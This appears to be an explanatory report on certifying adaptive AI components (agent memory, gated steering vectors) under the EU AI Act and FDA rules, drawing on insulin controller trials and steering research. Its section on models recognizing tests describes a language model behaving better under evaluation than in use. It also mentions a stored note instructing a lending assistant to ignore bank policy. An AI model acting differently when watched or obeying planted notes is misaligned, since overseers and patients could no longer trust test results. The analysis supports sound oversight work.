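Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that providers should keep versions of an agent's runtime state, as they do of its software. Without a record of the earlier state, providers can't measure whether the adaptation they anticipated has become a substantial modification. They conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements.

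Suppose the lending assistant flags a problem in a loan application in March but not in an identical application in June. In the meantime, it has stored new memories and its provider has installed a new steering vector. If the bank has kept both versions of each, it can rerun the application in four combinations:

| | March vector | June vector |
|---|---|---|
| **March memories** | Original system | Shows the effect of the vector |
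| **June memories** | Shows the effect of the memories | Current system |

The bank would have to run each combination many times, because a language model's answers can vary by chance. If the assistant flagged the problem in 29% of runs in March and 10.8% in June, 100 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a fall from 29% to 27% would take about 8,000 runs of each.

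Some proposed control systems would keep part of the necessary record. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes combining a versioned audit trail with deterministic rules, so that an auditor can reproduce any risk decision based on those rules. The record would show why the rules allowed an agent to send a payment, but not why the language model proposed it.

Akhtyamov likewise distinguishes recording changes from being able to reproduce behaviour. All 43,814 records in his simulated credit pipelines passed their integrity checks, but a bank would also need the same model version, the same text-generation settings and saved copies of the agent's tool outputs to reproduce an answer.

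A provider can recognise some changes without all of this. It can detect a replaced vector by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with that of the approved version, and a new intended purpose may be obvious from an advertisement. It needs to rerun cases mainly to find out what a change did.

Keeping every memory may also conflict with privacy law. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority wants strict retention limits on agents' memories and a way for people to have their data erased. If a bank erases a customer's information, it can no longer rerun that customer's case exactly. It could keep a permanent set of invented applications for comparing versions, but these would not help it reconstruct what happened to a real applicant.

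### The case against counting every response as a change

If every response that depended on stored information counted as a change, approval would become unworkable. Control-IQ would count as changed up to 288 times a day. A bank whose 500 loan officers each saved four notes a day would change its lending assistant 2,000 times a day. No notified body could review that many changes, and providers would probably remove useful memory from their products.

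*Mind The Gap* (2026) warns that regulators might demand recertification when "the system has not changed at all" if they accept descriptions of stored context or retrieved documents as learning. It objects to documents from the New South Wales government, the Bank of Singapore and New Zealand that use this description.

The paper is right that reading a stored note does not retrain a model, and that regulators should not treat it as retraining. But it goes too far in concluding that the system stays the same. The AI Act applies to whole systems as well as to models, and a note can change how a system answers later. The Act's definition of an AI system mentions "adaptiveness after deployment", which Nannini and colleagues read as covering accumulated memory. On that reading, the provider should assess before sale how the memory works, so that storing another note counts as ordinary operation.

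The dispute over whether memory counts as "learning" therefore matters less than it seems to. If memory does count, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider planned and assessed, and if not, the definition in Article 3(23) already excludes changes that the provider foresaw. Either way, the provider has to show how memory can change the system's behaviour.

The provider of a lending assistant can test the effects of its memory much more easily if the memory is small. If the assistant can store only which of ten report formats an officer prefers, the provider can test all ten. But if it can store any 100 words, a note might contain an instruction to ignore the bank's lending policy. The provider could limit notes to fixed fields, delete them after a set period, and prevent one officer's notes from affecting another's cases. To allow free text, it would need stronger evidence or a narrower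 use for the assistant.

CERRE also argues against a broad reading, because providers might stop improving their systems to avoid new assessments. Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a lighter rule, are among the members that supported or contributed to the series in which its analysis appeared. As a safeguard, CERRE suggests that the authorities could require a periodic check on whether many small updates had together become a substantial modification. This would suit systems with memory particularly well, because no single note is likely to matter much. The bank could run the same invented applications every three months and compare the results with those of the version it first assessed.

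Some changes that need no new assessment still matter to users. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out in *Update Opacity* that people learn over time when to trust a system, and that an update can make this experience misleading. A doctor who has learned that a program gives too many false warnings about elderly patients may keep ignoring those warnings after an update makes them accurate. Telling doctors about every update would overwhelm them, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling each group of users only about changes large enough to affect how they should use the system.

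## Can testing establish how a component behaves across contexts?

Under the EU AI Act, whether a provider has to reassess a system depends on what the first assessment covered. That assessment may include a few thousand tests, while a component that responds to its context may operate in millions of situations. Medical controllers that adapt to each patient provide the best evidence that limited testing can be enough.

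### Automated insulin dosing

Every few minutes, an automated insulin system such as Control-IQ predicts the wearer's glucose from sensor readings, calculates a dose and checks it against fixed limits before the pump delivers it. A simplified version of the calculation is:

dose = (G − T)/S − I

G is the predicted glucose, T is the target, S is how far one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose, and I is the insulin from earlier doses that has not yet acted. If G is 220 mg/dL, T is 120, S is 50 and I is 0.8 units, the software calculates a dose of 1.2 units. If the limit is 1 unit, the pump delivers 1 unit, and the software recalculates five minutes later.

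The limit matters because too much insulin is harder to correct than too little. A pump that has delivered too little can deliver more in five minutes, but no one can remove insulin already delivered, so a wearer who has received too much has to eat sugar before low glucose causes confusion, a seizure or death. Controllers therefore deliver insulin more conservatively when data are missing. After 20 minutes without sensor readings, Omnipod 5, a competitor of Control-IQ, delivers no more than its preprogrammed background rate, according to Innolitics.

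FDA's special controls for these devices, in 21 CFR 862.1356, require the maker to have clinical data that represent the intended patients and the situations in which they will use the device. If the label names several insulins, the maker needs data on each one or a clinical reason why the data are unnecessary. The label must rule out use in children unless evidence shows it is safe. FDA therefore doesn't assume that good results in adults on one insulin will carry over to children or to another insulin. It can also require the maker to collect data after sale to look for rare adverse events.

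### The Control-IQ and iLet trials

The main trial of Control-IQ lasted six months and included 168 people aged 14 to 71 with type 1 diabetes. According to the American College of Physicians' summary, *Closed-loop system offers better control than pump with sensor, six-month trial finds* (2019), researchers at seven US university centres assigned twice as many people to the automated system as to an ordinary pump with a sensor. The automated group's glucose was in the usual target range, 70 to 180 mg/dL, 71% of the time. Dexcom, which makes the sensor, adds in its own summary, *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, that the benefits users had after a month lasted for the rest of the trial.

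The iLet, a "bionic pancreas" from the US company Beta Bionics, adapts more than Control-IQ. Other automated systems need at least some information about the wearer's existing insulin treatment, but the iLet starts from body weight alone and continually adjusts its dosing to the wearer's needs. *Closed-loop therapy*, a review of these systems, describes the iLet's three algorithms, one each for background insulin, corrections and meals. The wearer announces each meal as usual size, larger or smaller, without counting carbohydrates, and can't change the dose.

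In the formula y = f(x; c(x, h)), the iLet's rule c stays fixed while the history h comes to reflect one person's insulin needs. After a few weeks, two people who started at the same weight might receive quite different doses for the same glucose reading.

*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) compared the iLet with people's usual care at 16 US centres. About 30% of the usual-care group already had an automated system, which made the comparison more demanding. The table also gives HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over roughly three months.

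| | Control-IQ | iLet |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 168, aged 14 to 71 | 326, aged 6 to 79 |
| Length | 6 months | 13 weeks |
| Comparison group | Pump and sensor | Usual care and sensor |
| Extra time in target range | 11 points (2.6 hours a day) | 11 points (2.6 hours a day) |
| Difference in HbA1c | −0.3 points | −0.5 points |
| Severe low glucose | None in either group | 10 episodes with the iLet, 3 with usual care |
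| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 1 case, in the automated group | None in either group |

During the trial, the iLet adapted to each user, producing settings that nobody had tested beforehand. The trial tested the rule for adapting, with each person as one test case. Chakraborty argues that one-time validation fails by design for systems that keep learning. The iLet is a partial counterexample, because a trial can test adaptation if the rule is fixed and the range of possible doses is limited.

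The trial was much less informative about rare harms such as severe low glucose, in which a person becomes too confused to treat themselves. There were 17.7 episodes per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 with usual care. Russell and colleagues found no significant difference, but with only 13 episodes in total, the true rate with the iLet could be anything from less than half the usual-care rate to about nine times as high.

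The iLet group also had 214 reported episodes of high glucose, compared with 2 in the other group. Nearly all came from failures of the infusion set, which carries insulin under the skin, and the trial required only the iLet group to report such failures. Two children had high glucose for long periods because the iLet was already giving the most insulin its algorithms allowed, under limits that guard against overdoses. They needed prescriptions for long-acting insulin.

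Later data mostly match the trial results. The review *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* reports that more than 20,000 US users of Control-IQ spent 71.5% of the time in range, almost exactly the trial's figure. Users with more aggressive settings spent more time in range, but also somewhat more time below it. In *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology*, Graham, Mueller and colleagues followed users after the system went on sale and found lower rates of severe low glucose and ketoacidosis than in historical data. Their study had no control group, and people who choose a new pump and join a study may be more careful than those in older records.

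The iLet's first users started with poorer glucose control than the trial's participants. Audioboom's *Real-World Impact of iLet Bionic Pancreas, With Steven Russell, MD, PhD*, a set of podcast notes, gives a mean starting HbA1c of 8.5% for 3,300 users, compared with 7.9% for the trial's iLet group. Beta Bionics' *Real World Data* still reports that the median user spent only 0.28% of the time below 54 mg/dL, or about four minutes a day, close to the trial's 0.3%. This is encouraging evidence that the rule works in a different population, but it comes from the maker, and a median doesn't show how the worst-affected users did.

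A larger study should measure the rare harms better. *The iLet Experience Study*, part of Beta Bionics' postmarket surveillance plan, is due to follow 1,875 people for a year and finish in June 2027. If severe low glucose is as common as it was in the trial, the study will record about 330 episodes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 2 per 100 person-years. This study has no control group either, so Beta Bionics will compare the results with registry data and the earlier trial.

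### Adaptive brain stimulation and simulated patients

In February 2025, the FDA approved Medtronic's adaptive deep brain stimulation system for Parkinson's disease. Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain, and conventional devices keep the current constant until somebody changes the setting. Medtronic's system measures a brain rhythm that tends to strengthen as slowness and stiffness worsen, and adjusts the current in response. A clinician sets upper and lower limits on the current for each patient.

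Those limits make the device easier to test. The clinician can try the strongest and weakest currents in the clinic and watch for side effects such as involuntary movements. This establishes that the patient can tolerate both extremes, at least for the length of the visit. The software may still not choose the best current at home, because the rhythm is a less direct guide to symptoms than a glucose reading is to glucose.

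FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically, such as insulin systems, ventilators and anaesthesia machines. Parts of it may also apply to implanted stimulators, which raise further questions about long-term use. In this non-binding guidance, FDA acknowledges that testing a device on animals or patients in every relevant situation may not be feasible, and describes how makers can also use simulated patients.

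Engineers can test a controller on thousands of simulated patients. They write equations for how the body responds to a treatment, then vary them to represent different people and changes in one person over a day or an illness. They can also simulate faults, such as a disconnected sensor, and test combinations too dangerous to try on a real person. In a more realistic version, they connect the actual device to the simulated body.

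Simulated test results depend on the equations used to model the body. If engineers test a controller on the same simplified model of the body they used to design it, the controller could pass because both contain the same mistake. FDA says manufacturers will generally need a different model for evaluation, which may be more detailed. It also recommends checking that model's predictions against data not used to build it.

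A controller can also hide a problem by working as intended. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally and a device keeps the blood pressure normal by giving more and more of a drug. The pressure alarm stays silent, so the staff may notice the bleeding too late. A tester who measured only blood pressure would record a success. To help staff notice such problems, the FDA recommends that the device show how much treatment it is giving, with alarms where necessary.

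### What makes these controllers testable

An insulin controller responds to a few numbers, mainly glucose, past doses and meals. Its response changes gradually over most of the range of these inputs, so a test result at a glucose level of 180 mg/dL is good evidence of how it will behave at 181. Because doctors agree on the glucose target, software can grade the outcome without expert review. With a reading every five minutes, a 13-week trial yields about 26,000 grades per person. Dose limits reduce the harm the controller can do in untested situations.

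Generative devices lack most of these advantages. FDA noted in 2024 that a chatbot could receive laboratory results, vital signs and free text in a combination that never came up during development. Changing one word, such as "can" to "can't", may reverse the right answer. Someone usually has to judge whether each reply is good, and limiting the length of a reply does not bound how much harm it can do.

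Even for a pump, a trial can miss an unusual kind of patient. If one person in 1,000 has a condition that the iLet handles badly, there was an 80% chance that none of the 219 people who used it in the trial had that condition.

### The arithmetic of rare modes

Suppose a tester runs n independent tests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance falls to 5%:

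(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A tester needs about 300 tests without a failure to show that a component fails less than 1% of the time. One failure in those 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

An adaptive component may need 300 tests for each operating mode, meaning each distinct way it changes the system's behaviour. An insulin chatbot's gate might have twelve modes, including ones for emergencies, questions about doses, and children. Testing all twelve would take 3,600 clean cases.

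If the tester draws those 3,600 cases at random from real use, they will not divide evenly among the modes:

| How often an input triggers the mode | Expected cases in 3,600 | Upper bound on the mode's failure rate if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 360 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 36 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 4 | 53% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Probably none | None |

With four clean cases, the exact 95% upper bound on the mode's failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. (The 3/n shortcut is accurate only for larger samples.) The overall result would still look excellent, since 3,600 clean tests put the failure rate across all inputs below 0.1%. But if the chatbot has a million conversations a year, the mode will arise about 1,000 times, and the tests can't rule out 500 failures among them.

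A maker could reasonably defend 500 failures in a million conversations as a low rate if the failures are mild and spread evenly among users. But an emergency mode is rarely active because emergencies are rare, and mistakes in an emergency can be fatal. If the trigger is a characteristic of the user, such as kidney failure, the same few people may get bad answers every time.

Chakraborty also criticizes averages for hiding rare, severe failures, and proposes measuring the expected harm among the worst 5% of cases. This would help but may still be too broad, because a mode that arises once in 1,000 inputs would make up at most 2% of that worst 5%. The maker would still have to report such a mode separately.

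A regulator who wants confidence in all twelve modes at once needs more tests. If every mode had a true failure rate of exactly 1%, each would have about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests, and the chance that at least one passed would be about 46%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes roughly 550 tests per mode, or 6,600 in total.

The cases also have to be independent. A tester could make 300 cases by wording each of 30 questions in ten ways. If the chatbot tends to get a question either right in every wording or wrong in all of them, those 300 cases provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones, and the bound is close to 10% instead of 1%.

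### Looking for rare cases on purpose

A tester who knows what triggers a rare mode can collect 300 examples of it directly. This is targeted sampling. The tester can then estimate the overall failure rate by weighting each mode's result:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₂p₁₂

Here w is the share of real inputs that trigger a mode, and p is the failure rate within that mode. If one input in 1,000 triggers the mode, random sampling would take about 300,000 inputs to produce 300 cases. If the component has a separate gate, the maker can run just the gate on 300,000 stored messages and ask clinicians to grade the device's answers to the 300 or so that trigger the mode.

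Real messages are better than invented ones for this purpose. A doctor who writes 300 examples of emergencies will probably describe the symptoms clearly, but a patient may mention chest pain in passing at the end of a question about diet. However, the gate selects which messages are stored, so any emergencies it fails to recognize will never reach the clinicians. The tester therefore also needs a random sample of messages that did not trigger the emergency mode, and finding a rare mistake in that sample brings back the original problem.

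Targeted sampling depends on testers knowing the modes. A design document lists the gate's settings, but the chatbot's behaviour may also depend on features that nobody thought to list, such as the language of the message or the order of the symptoms. Boeing's engineers knew what MCAS would do when its sensor reading was high, but their simulator tests didn't include a false reading together with all the alarms it would set off.

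Testers can use statistics to estimate how much behaviour they have missed. In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating how often new categories will appear. If testers sort 3,600 random inputs by the kind of behaviour they produce, and nine kinds appear exactly once, then about one in 400 future inputs (9/3,600) will produce an unseen kind. This assumes that future users resemble past ones and that testers can tell the kinds apart. The estimate does not indicate what the unseen behaviour will be, so a maker could use it to decide whether to keep testing, but not to show that the remaining cases are safe.

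### Testing whole sequences

When a component keeps a history, a test has to cover a sequence of inputs. Twelve modes allow 132 possible switches from one to another, and testing each switch 300 times would take 39,600 sequences. A conversation of ten messages could follow any of 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, sequences of modes.

FDA recommends that makers of closed-loop devices design the switches between control algorithms so that switching does not harm treatment. That is manageable for a device with three modes, which has only six possible switches. In the iLet trial, longer sequences came from participants' ordinary lives, with each person contributing up to 13 weeks of meals, exercise and missing sensor data. The trial therefore contained millions of readings but only 219 largely independent histories with the device.

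*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents also need tests of whole sequences of steps, because their failures often arise from how planning, memory and tools interact. For example, an agent might record a patient's weight in pounds as kilograms and, several steps later, calculate a drug dose correctly from the wrong weight, so a test of the calculation alone would miss the error.

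Few studies examine how such systems behave over long periods. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues mapped, 105 mainly concerned behaviour in general and only 14 mainly concerned validity over time. One person screened the papers, and the counts don't measure research quality, but the difference is large enough that the shortage is probably real.

### Consistency and framing in language models

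A language model's answers can also vary by chance. Mirto and colleagues conclude that testers of AI agents have to establish how much variation is acceptable, as well as whether they can reproduce a result.

Suppose a chatbot answers 97% of test questions correctly when asked each one once. If it always fails the same 3%, it will answer 97% correctly every time when asked each question five times, and the maker can find and correct the failures. But if every question has a separate 3% chance of going wrong on each try, the chatbot will answer only 86% correctly all five times. A maker who tests each question once and corrects the failures will then miss many unreliable cases.

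Running each test once doesn't measure how consistently a chatbot succeeds. A medical device has to be dependable as well as usually right, so its maker needs to repeat each test.

A chatbot's answers might also depend on how a message describes its sender. Suppose a chatbot gives poor answers to 10% of questions when the sender is described as a nurse, and to 16% of the same questions when the sender is described as a patient. A maker who tested it only on messages from nurses would underestimate how often it fails patients.

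An engineer would probably not list the sender's job as an operating mode. A new version of the model might also respond differently to the sender's job, so the maker would have to repeat the comparison each time it replaced the model.

Detecting the difference between 10% and 16% would take about 500 questions from each kind of sender, if the tester used a separate set for each. A maker who suspected that a chatbot treated patients, nurses and examiners differently could run this test, but repeating it for every feature of a message that might matter would be impractical.

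### When a model recognizes a test

Each of these calculations assumes that a component behaves the same way in tests as in use. That is a safe assumption for an insulin controller, because a glucose reading of 180 is the same number in a trial and at home. But the people around the controller may behave differently in a trial, which is one reason to collect data after sale. In the iLet trial, the iLet group had 64 unscheduled visits, and the usual-care group, which was half the size, had 12.

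Invented names or exam-style wording in a prompt may reveal to a language model that it is being tested. Suppose a maker updates a chatbot, and the new version gives fewer dangerous answers in tests but more often remarks that it is being tested. The new version may be safer, or it may have behaved better because it detected the test. The rate of dangerous answers alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

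Regulators have met a simpler version of this problem. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to run their full emission controls only during those tests. US authorities said in 2015 that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The laboratory measurements were accurate but did not show what the cars emitted in normal driving. Training could make a language model behave differently in tests and in use without anyone intending to deceive regulators.

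Suppose a model recognizes a share r of the test cases and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Only the remaining cases provide evidence about ordinary use, so the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3/(n(1 − r))

If the model recognizes 90% of 300 failure-free cases as tests, only the other 30 count, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 10%. The tester could restore the 1% bound by running 3,000 cases, but if the model recognizes every case, adding more won't help. The tester also doesn't know what share the model recognizes. Counting the cases where it writes "this looks like a test" gives only a minimum, because a model may respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them.

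Makers can reduce the problem by using inputs from real service, as in the shadow deployments that FDA's discussion paper describes. This removes most of the clues but supplies few rare emergencies. The maker could add written emergencies to these inputs and compare the chatbot's answers with its answers to the few real ones. If the chatbot did much better on the written cases, the maker could not use them to bound the failure rate. But with only four real emergencies to compare, the maker might not be able to tell whether it did better. For errors that are both rare and dangerous, the maker would also need an enforceable limit, such as a separate program that blocks any recommended insulin dose above a fixed maximum.

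## Is the steering of language models predictable enough to certify?

Makers of insulin controllers can test an adaptive device because they have equations that roughly describe how insulin acts on glucose. Steering alters a language model's internal activations as it runs, and nobody has comparable equations for predicting how each alteration will change the answers, so engineers have to find out by experiment.

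### How steering works

A language model turns each token of text into a list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list layer by layer before it predicts the next token. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token.

Some traits of a text, such as its sentiment, correspond roughly to a direction in the model's activations. Moving the activations in that direction tends to strengthen the trait in the model's output. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that this holds for some traits but almost certainly not for all.

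To find a direction, engineers collect contrasting examples, such as 100 cautious answers to medical questions and 100 careless ones. They run both sets through the model, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the careless average from the cautious one. If a model had only two activations per token, the averages might be (3, 5) for cautious answers and (0, 1) for careless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so dividing by 5 gives the steering vector v = (0.6, 0.8).

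While the model writes an answer, software adds a multiple of this vector to its activations:

h′ = h + α(x)v

Here h stands for the activations at one layer (not the stored history, as in the earlier formula), h′ for the steered activations, and α(x) for the strength of steering on input x. If h is (1, 2) and the strength is 5, h′ is (4, 6), and the later layers use h′ instead of h. If α(x) is zero, the model runs unchanged.

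### Gates, learned controllers and routers

Constant steering uses the same α for every input, so the result is a fixed model that a maker can test like any other new version. Conditional steering adds a gate that sets α from the input. In conditional activation steering (CAST), a 2024 method, the gate is either open or shut, and the software adds the vector at one fixed strength only when the gate is open.

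Learned controllers can adjust steering in more ways. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) trained a controller on only ten example answers per task to calculate a separate strength for each token at each layer. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that picks a vector from a pool to match each input. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, it scored 9.9% higher on average than the best method that used the same vector for every input. *SteerVLM* (2025) describes a small neural network that sets a different strength for each activation.

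A router sends each input to one of several models without changing their activations. For instance, it might send questions about opening hours to a cheap model and questions about symptoms to a stronger one. The medical system in *Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?* (2026) is similar, but its classifier picks a steering vector instead of a model, depending on whether the question concerns triage, medical literature or a patient question. The maker of a router can test each model separately, but a patient may still get the wrong model if the router misclassifies the question.

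### Why most activations can be mistakes

Suppose an insulin chatbot has a gate that should open and steer the model towards caution when a message describes an emergency, as 1% of messages do. The gate opens on 95% of emergency messages and, by mistake, on 2% of the others. Out of 100,000 messages, it opens on 950 of the 1,000 emergencies and 1,980 of the 99,000 ordinary messages. About 68% of activations (1,980 out of 2,930) are therefore mistakes, even though the gate is correct on 98% of messages.

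This happens because emergencies are rare. If 10% of messages were emergencies, only 16% of the same gate's activations would be mistakes. When only 1% are emergencies, the maker would have to cut the false-activation rate below 0.96% to make most activations correct, and a stricter gate usually misses more emergencies.

*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two gates on two open Google models. One gate detects false claims in a user's message, and the other detects pressure to change a correct answer. On ordinary questions, the first opened about 4% of the time and the second about 2%. At that rate, if 1% of messages contained a false claim, about 80% of the first gate's openings would be mistakes, even if it caught every false claim.

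The false-activation rate also depends on which ordinary messages the maker tests, because an honest request to fix an error looks a lot like pressure. When Tripathi and colleagues planted a wrong answer in the conversation and asked the models to recheck the patient's record, the smaller model's false-claim gate opened almost fully, averaging 0.993 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 1,000 of the ordinary messages in the first example were corrections like these, and the gate opened on all of them, it would open mistakenly 2,960 times, or in 76% of its activations.

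The harm from these mistakes depends on how often steering spoils an answer that didn't need it. If it spoils one in 100, the 1,980 mistakes spoil about 20 answers, which is probably acceptable in exchange for more caution in 950 emergencies, but at one in five they spoil about 400. Tripathi and colleagues found that steered and unsteered models gave almost identical answers to ordinary questions on average, but that average mostly reflects questions on which the gates stayed shut. A maker could learn more by forcing the gate open on ordinary questions and grading the answers.

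*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a gate that weakens steering on prompts unlike its reference data and turns steering off for the most unusual ones. The gate limits side effects but is a poor choice if steering is the safeguard, because a patient who described an emergency in an unusual way would lose the protection.

### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

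A maker could also write an instruction into the prompt or train the model further (fine-tuning). *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, using 500 concepts, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. A poor score on any of the three sharply lowers the overall score.

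| Method | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns a vector and its strength together | 0.54 |
| Constant steering with a difference of averages | 0.24 |
| Constant steering with a sparse autoencoder | 0.17 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into many candidate features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) later found that these features could come close to LoRA's score if engineers used labelled examples to choose them.

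*AxBench* also shows that a vector can be good at detecting a concept but bad at making a model produce it. Vectors from a simple classifier ranked a passage containing the concept above one without it about 94% of the time, but scored only 0.10 for steering. A regulator therefore can't treat accurate detection as evidence that a vector steers well.

Steering that adapts to the input has done better than constant steering. Hsu and colleagues tested 11 tasks on four models, with 50 test prompts per task. Averaged over the models, their learned controller succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 66% for constant steering. A simpler method that used a gate to scale one fixed strength reached only 67%, so adding a gate doesn't help much unless it also sets the strength well. On the ten tasks where the controller could be compared with LoRA, it scored 79% and LoRA 76%. All the methods had very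 few training examples, which probably favoured steering.

*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models could be made to answer in a particular language and show a particular behaviour, such as formality, at the same time, in 126 combinations. Gates trained together scored 82.5 out of 100, compared with 72.4 for prompting and 49.6 for constant steering. Prompting is therefore no longer clearly better than steering, although the result depends on the task.

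But gates trained separately and then combined scored only 64.8, because each had been trained on activations that the other had not altered. A manufacturer that adds a second gate to an approved product therefore has to retest the first, even if the first is unchanged.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can improve a model's behavior on average and still have the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) first showed how common this is. In many of its datasets, steering had the opposite effect on almost half of the inputs.

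Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why steering is unreliable. They used 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and attitudes, built each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others. Steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. A small drop in likelihood doesn't always change the model's answer, so fewer than a third of the answers may have got worse.

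Steering worked best when the pairs of examples all pointed in a similar direction. Vectors built from the same questions with different prompts sometimes pointed in almost unrelated directions, though the prompts had less effect on average performance. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found larger differences in performance. Across three models, steering's success rate changed substantially when engineers changed only the text and position from which they took the activations. A maker would therefore need to record how it built a vector as well as the vector itself.

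In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) set their pass marks before seeing the results. They used a steering vector to stop Qwen3-14B, an open Chinese model, from agreeing with users who were wrong. They compared this vector with 960 control vectors, adjusted so that each disturbed the model equally on neutral prompts. On average, the real vector had a larger effect than all but four of the controls. Those four came from the same examples with some labels swapped, and pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector.

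The average was impressive, but steering moved at least seven of the 128 test items clearly in the wrong direction. The vector failed the test that Luo and colleagues had set for the worst-affected items. A regulator would care most about those items, because better answers for everyone else don't help a patient who gets a more dangerous one.

### New contexts and side effects

A vector may also stop working outside the setting in which engineers built it. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) notes that early vectors often came from multiple-choice questions, which limited their use in open-ended writing. Luo and colleagues' vectors did not improve accuracy on independent data in any of the cases they had selected. But Gurgurov and colleagues built their behaviour vectors from English text alone and used them successfully in other languages. Their gates also worked in six languages not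 used in training. Style and language seem to transfer better than truthfulness, though these studies used different models and measures.

Side effects grow with the strength of steering. In *AxBench*, stronger steering made every method worse at following the user's instructions. Gurgurov and colleagues measured the effect on general knowledge and reasoning in two Llama models:

| | Average accuracy |
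|---|---|
| No steering | 70.7% |
| One trait, learned gate | 68.1% |
| One trait, constant steering | 62.3% |
| Two traits, gates trained together | 63.9% |
| Two traits, constant steering | 41.6% |

A gate prevents most of the accuracy loss from steering a single trait, but steering two traits still lowers accuracy by about seven percentage points. That hardly matters for a chatbot that tells jokes, but a medical device that got seven more questions wrong in every 100 would need a large benefit to compensate.

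Tests of general ability can also miss the damage. Hsu and colleagues found that steering a model towards one task barely affected broad instruction-following but could greatly reduce performance on narrower tasks. In another experiment, cited in the thesis on unreliability, steering a model towards positive sentiment made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. A maker who steered a chatbot to sound friendlier would have no obvious reason to retest whether it refuses such requests.

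### Tests in medicine and finance

The most encouraging medical result comes from the gated system of Tripathi and colleagues. They asked two models questions about 200 patient records, then challenged the models' correct answers four times, with increasing insistence, in 600 sequences per model. Without steering, the smaller model, MedGemma (4 billion parameters), abandoned its correct answer at some point in 570 sequences. With steering, it kept its correct answer longer in 551 sequences and abandoned it sooner in 12. The larger model, Gemma 3, kept its answer longer in 487 and abandoned it sooner in 48.

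Steering helped the model hold out longer against false claims, but not necessarily indefinitely, and another language model did most of the grading. Three experts agreed on the better answer every time, but they saw only 18 comparisons. Steering also made the model slightly more likely to reject correct information. When asked to correct a planted error in 100 cases, the steered MedGemma twice rejected information that the record supported. A chatbot that resists false claims about a potassium level is useful only if it still accepts a nurse's correction of a real mistake.

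Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct medical reasoning with steering, focusing on questions that a model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A detector recognized these failures better than chance, though it caught only about a third of them. Liu then tried 29 forms of steering on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,273 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, and none reliably improved accuracy.

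Steering still changed 38% to 56% of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined closely, and more of the changes were harmful than helpful. Steering along a direction common to several kinds of error cut accuracy by 12.1 points. A small neural network that altered activations in a more complex way raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and making 104 wrong. Asking the unsteered model each question ten times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points. This takes ten times the computation, but a hospital could reasonably prefer it to steering.

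*Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering helped three models find pneumonia in 624 chest X-rays of children. Steering with a pneumonia vector raised MedGemma's F1 score, which combines the share of pneumonia cases a model catches with the share of its positive results that are correct, from 0.58 to 0.87. But a vector built only from "yes" and "no" phrasing did just as well, so steering may only have made the model more likely to answer "yes". Choosing a better cut-off for a positive result, without steering, gave MedGemma a score of 0.89.

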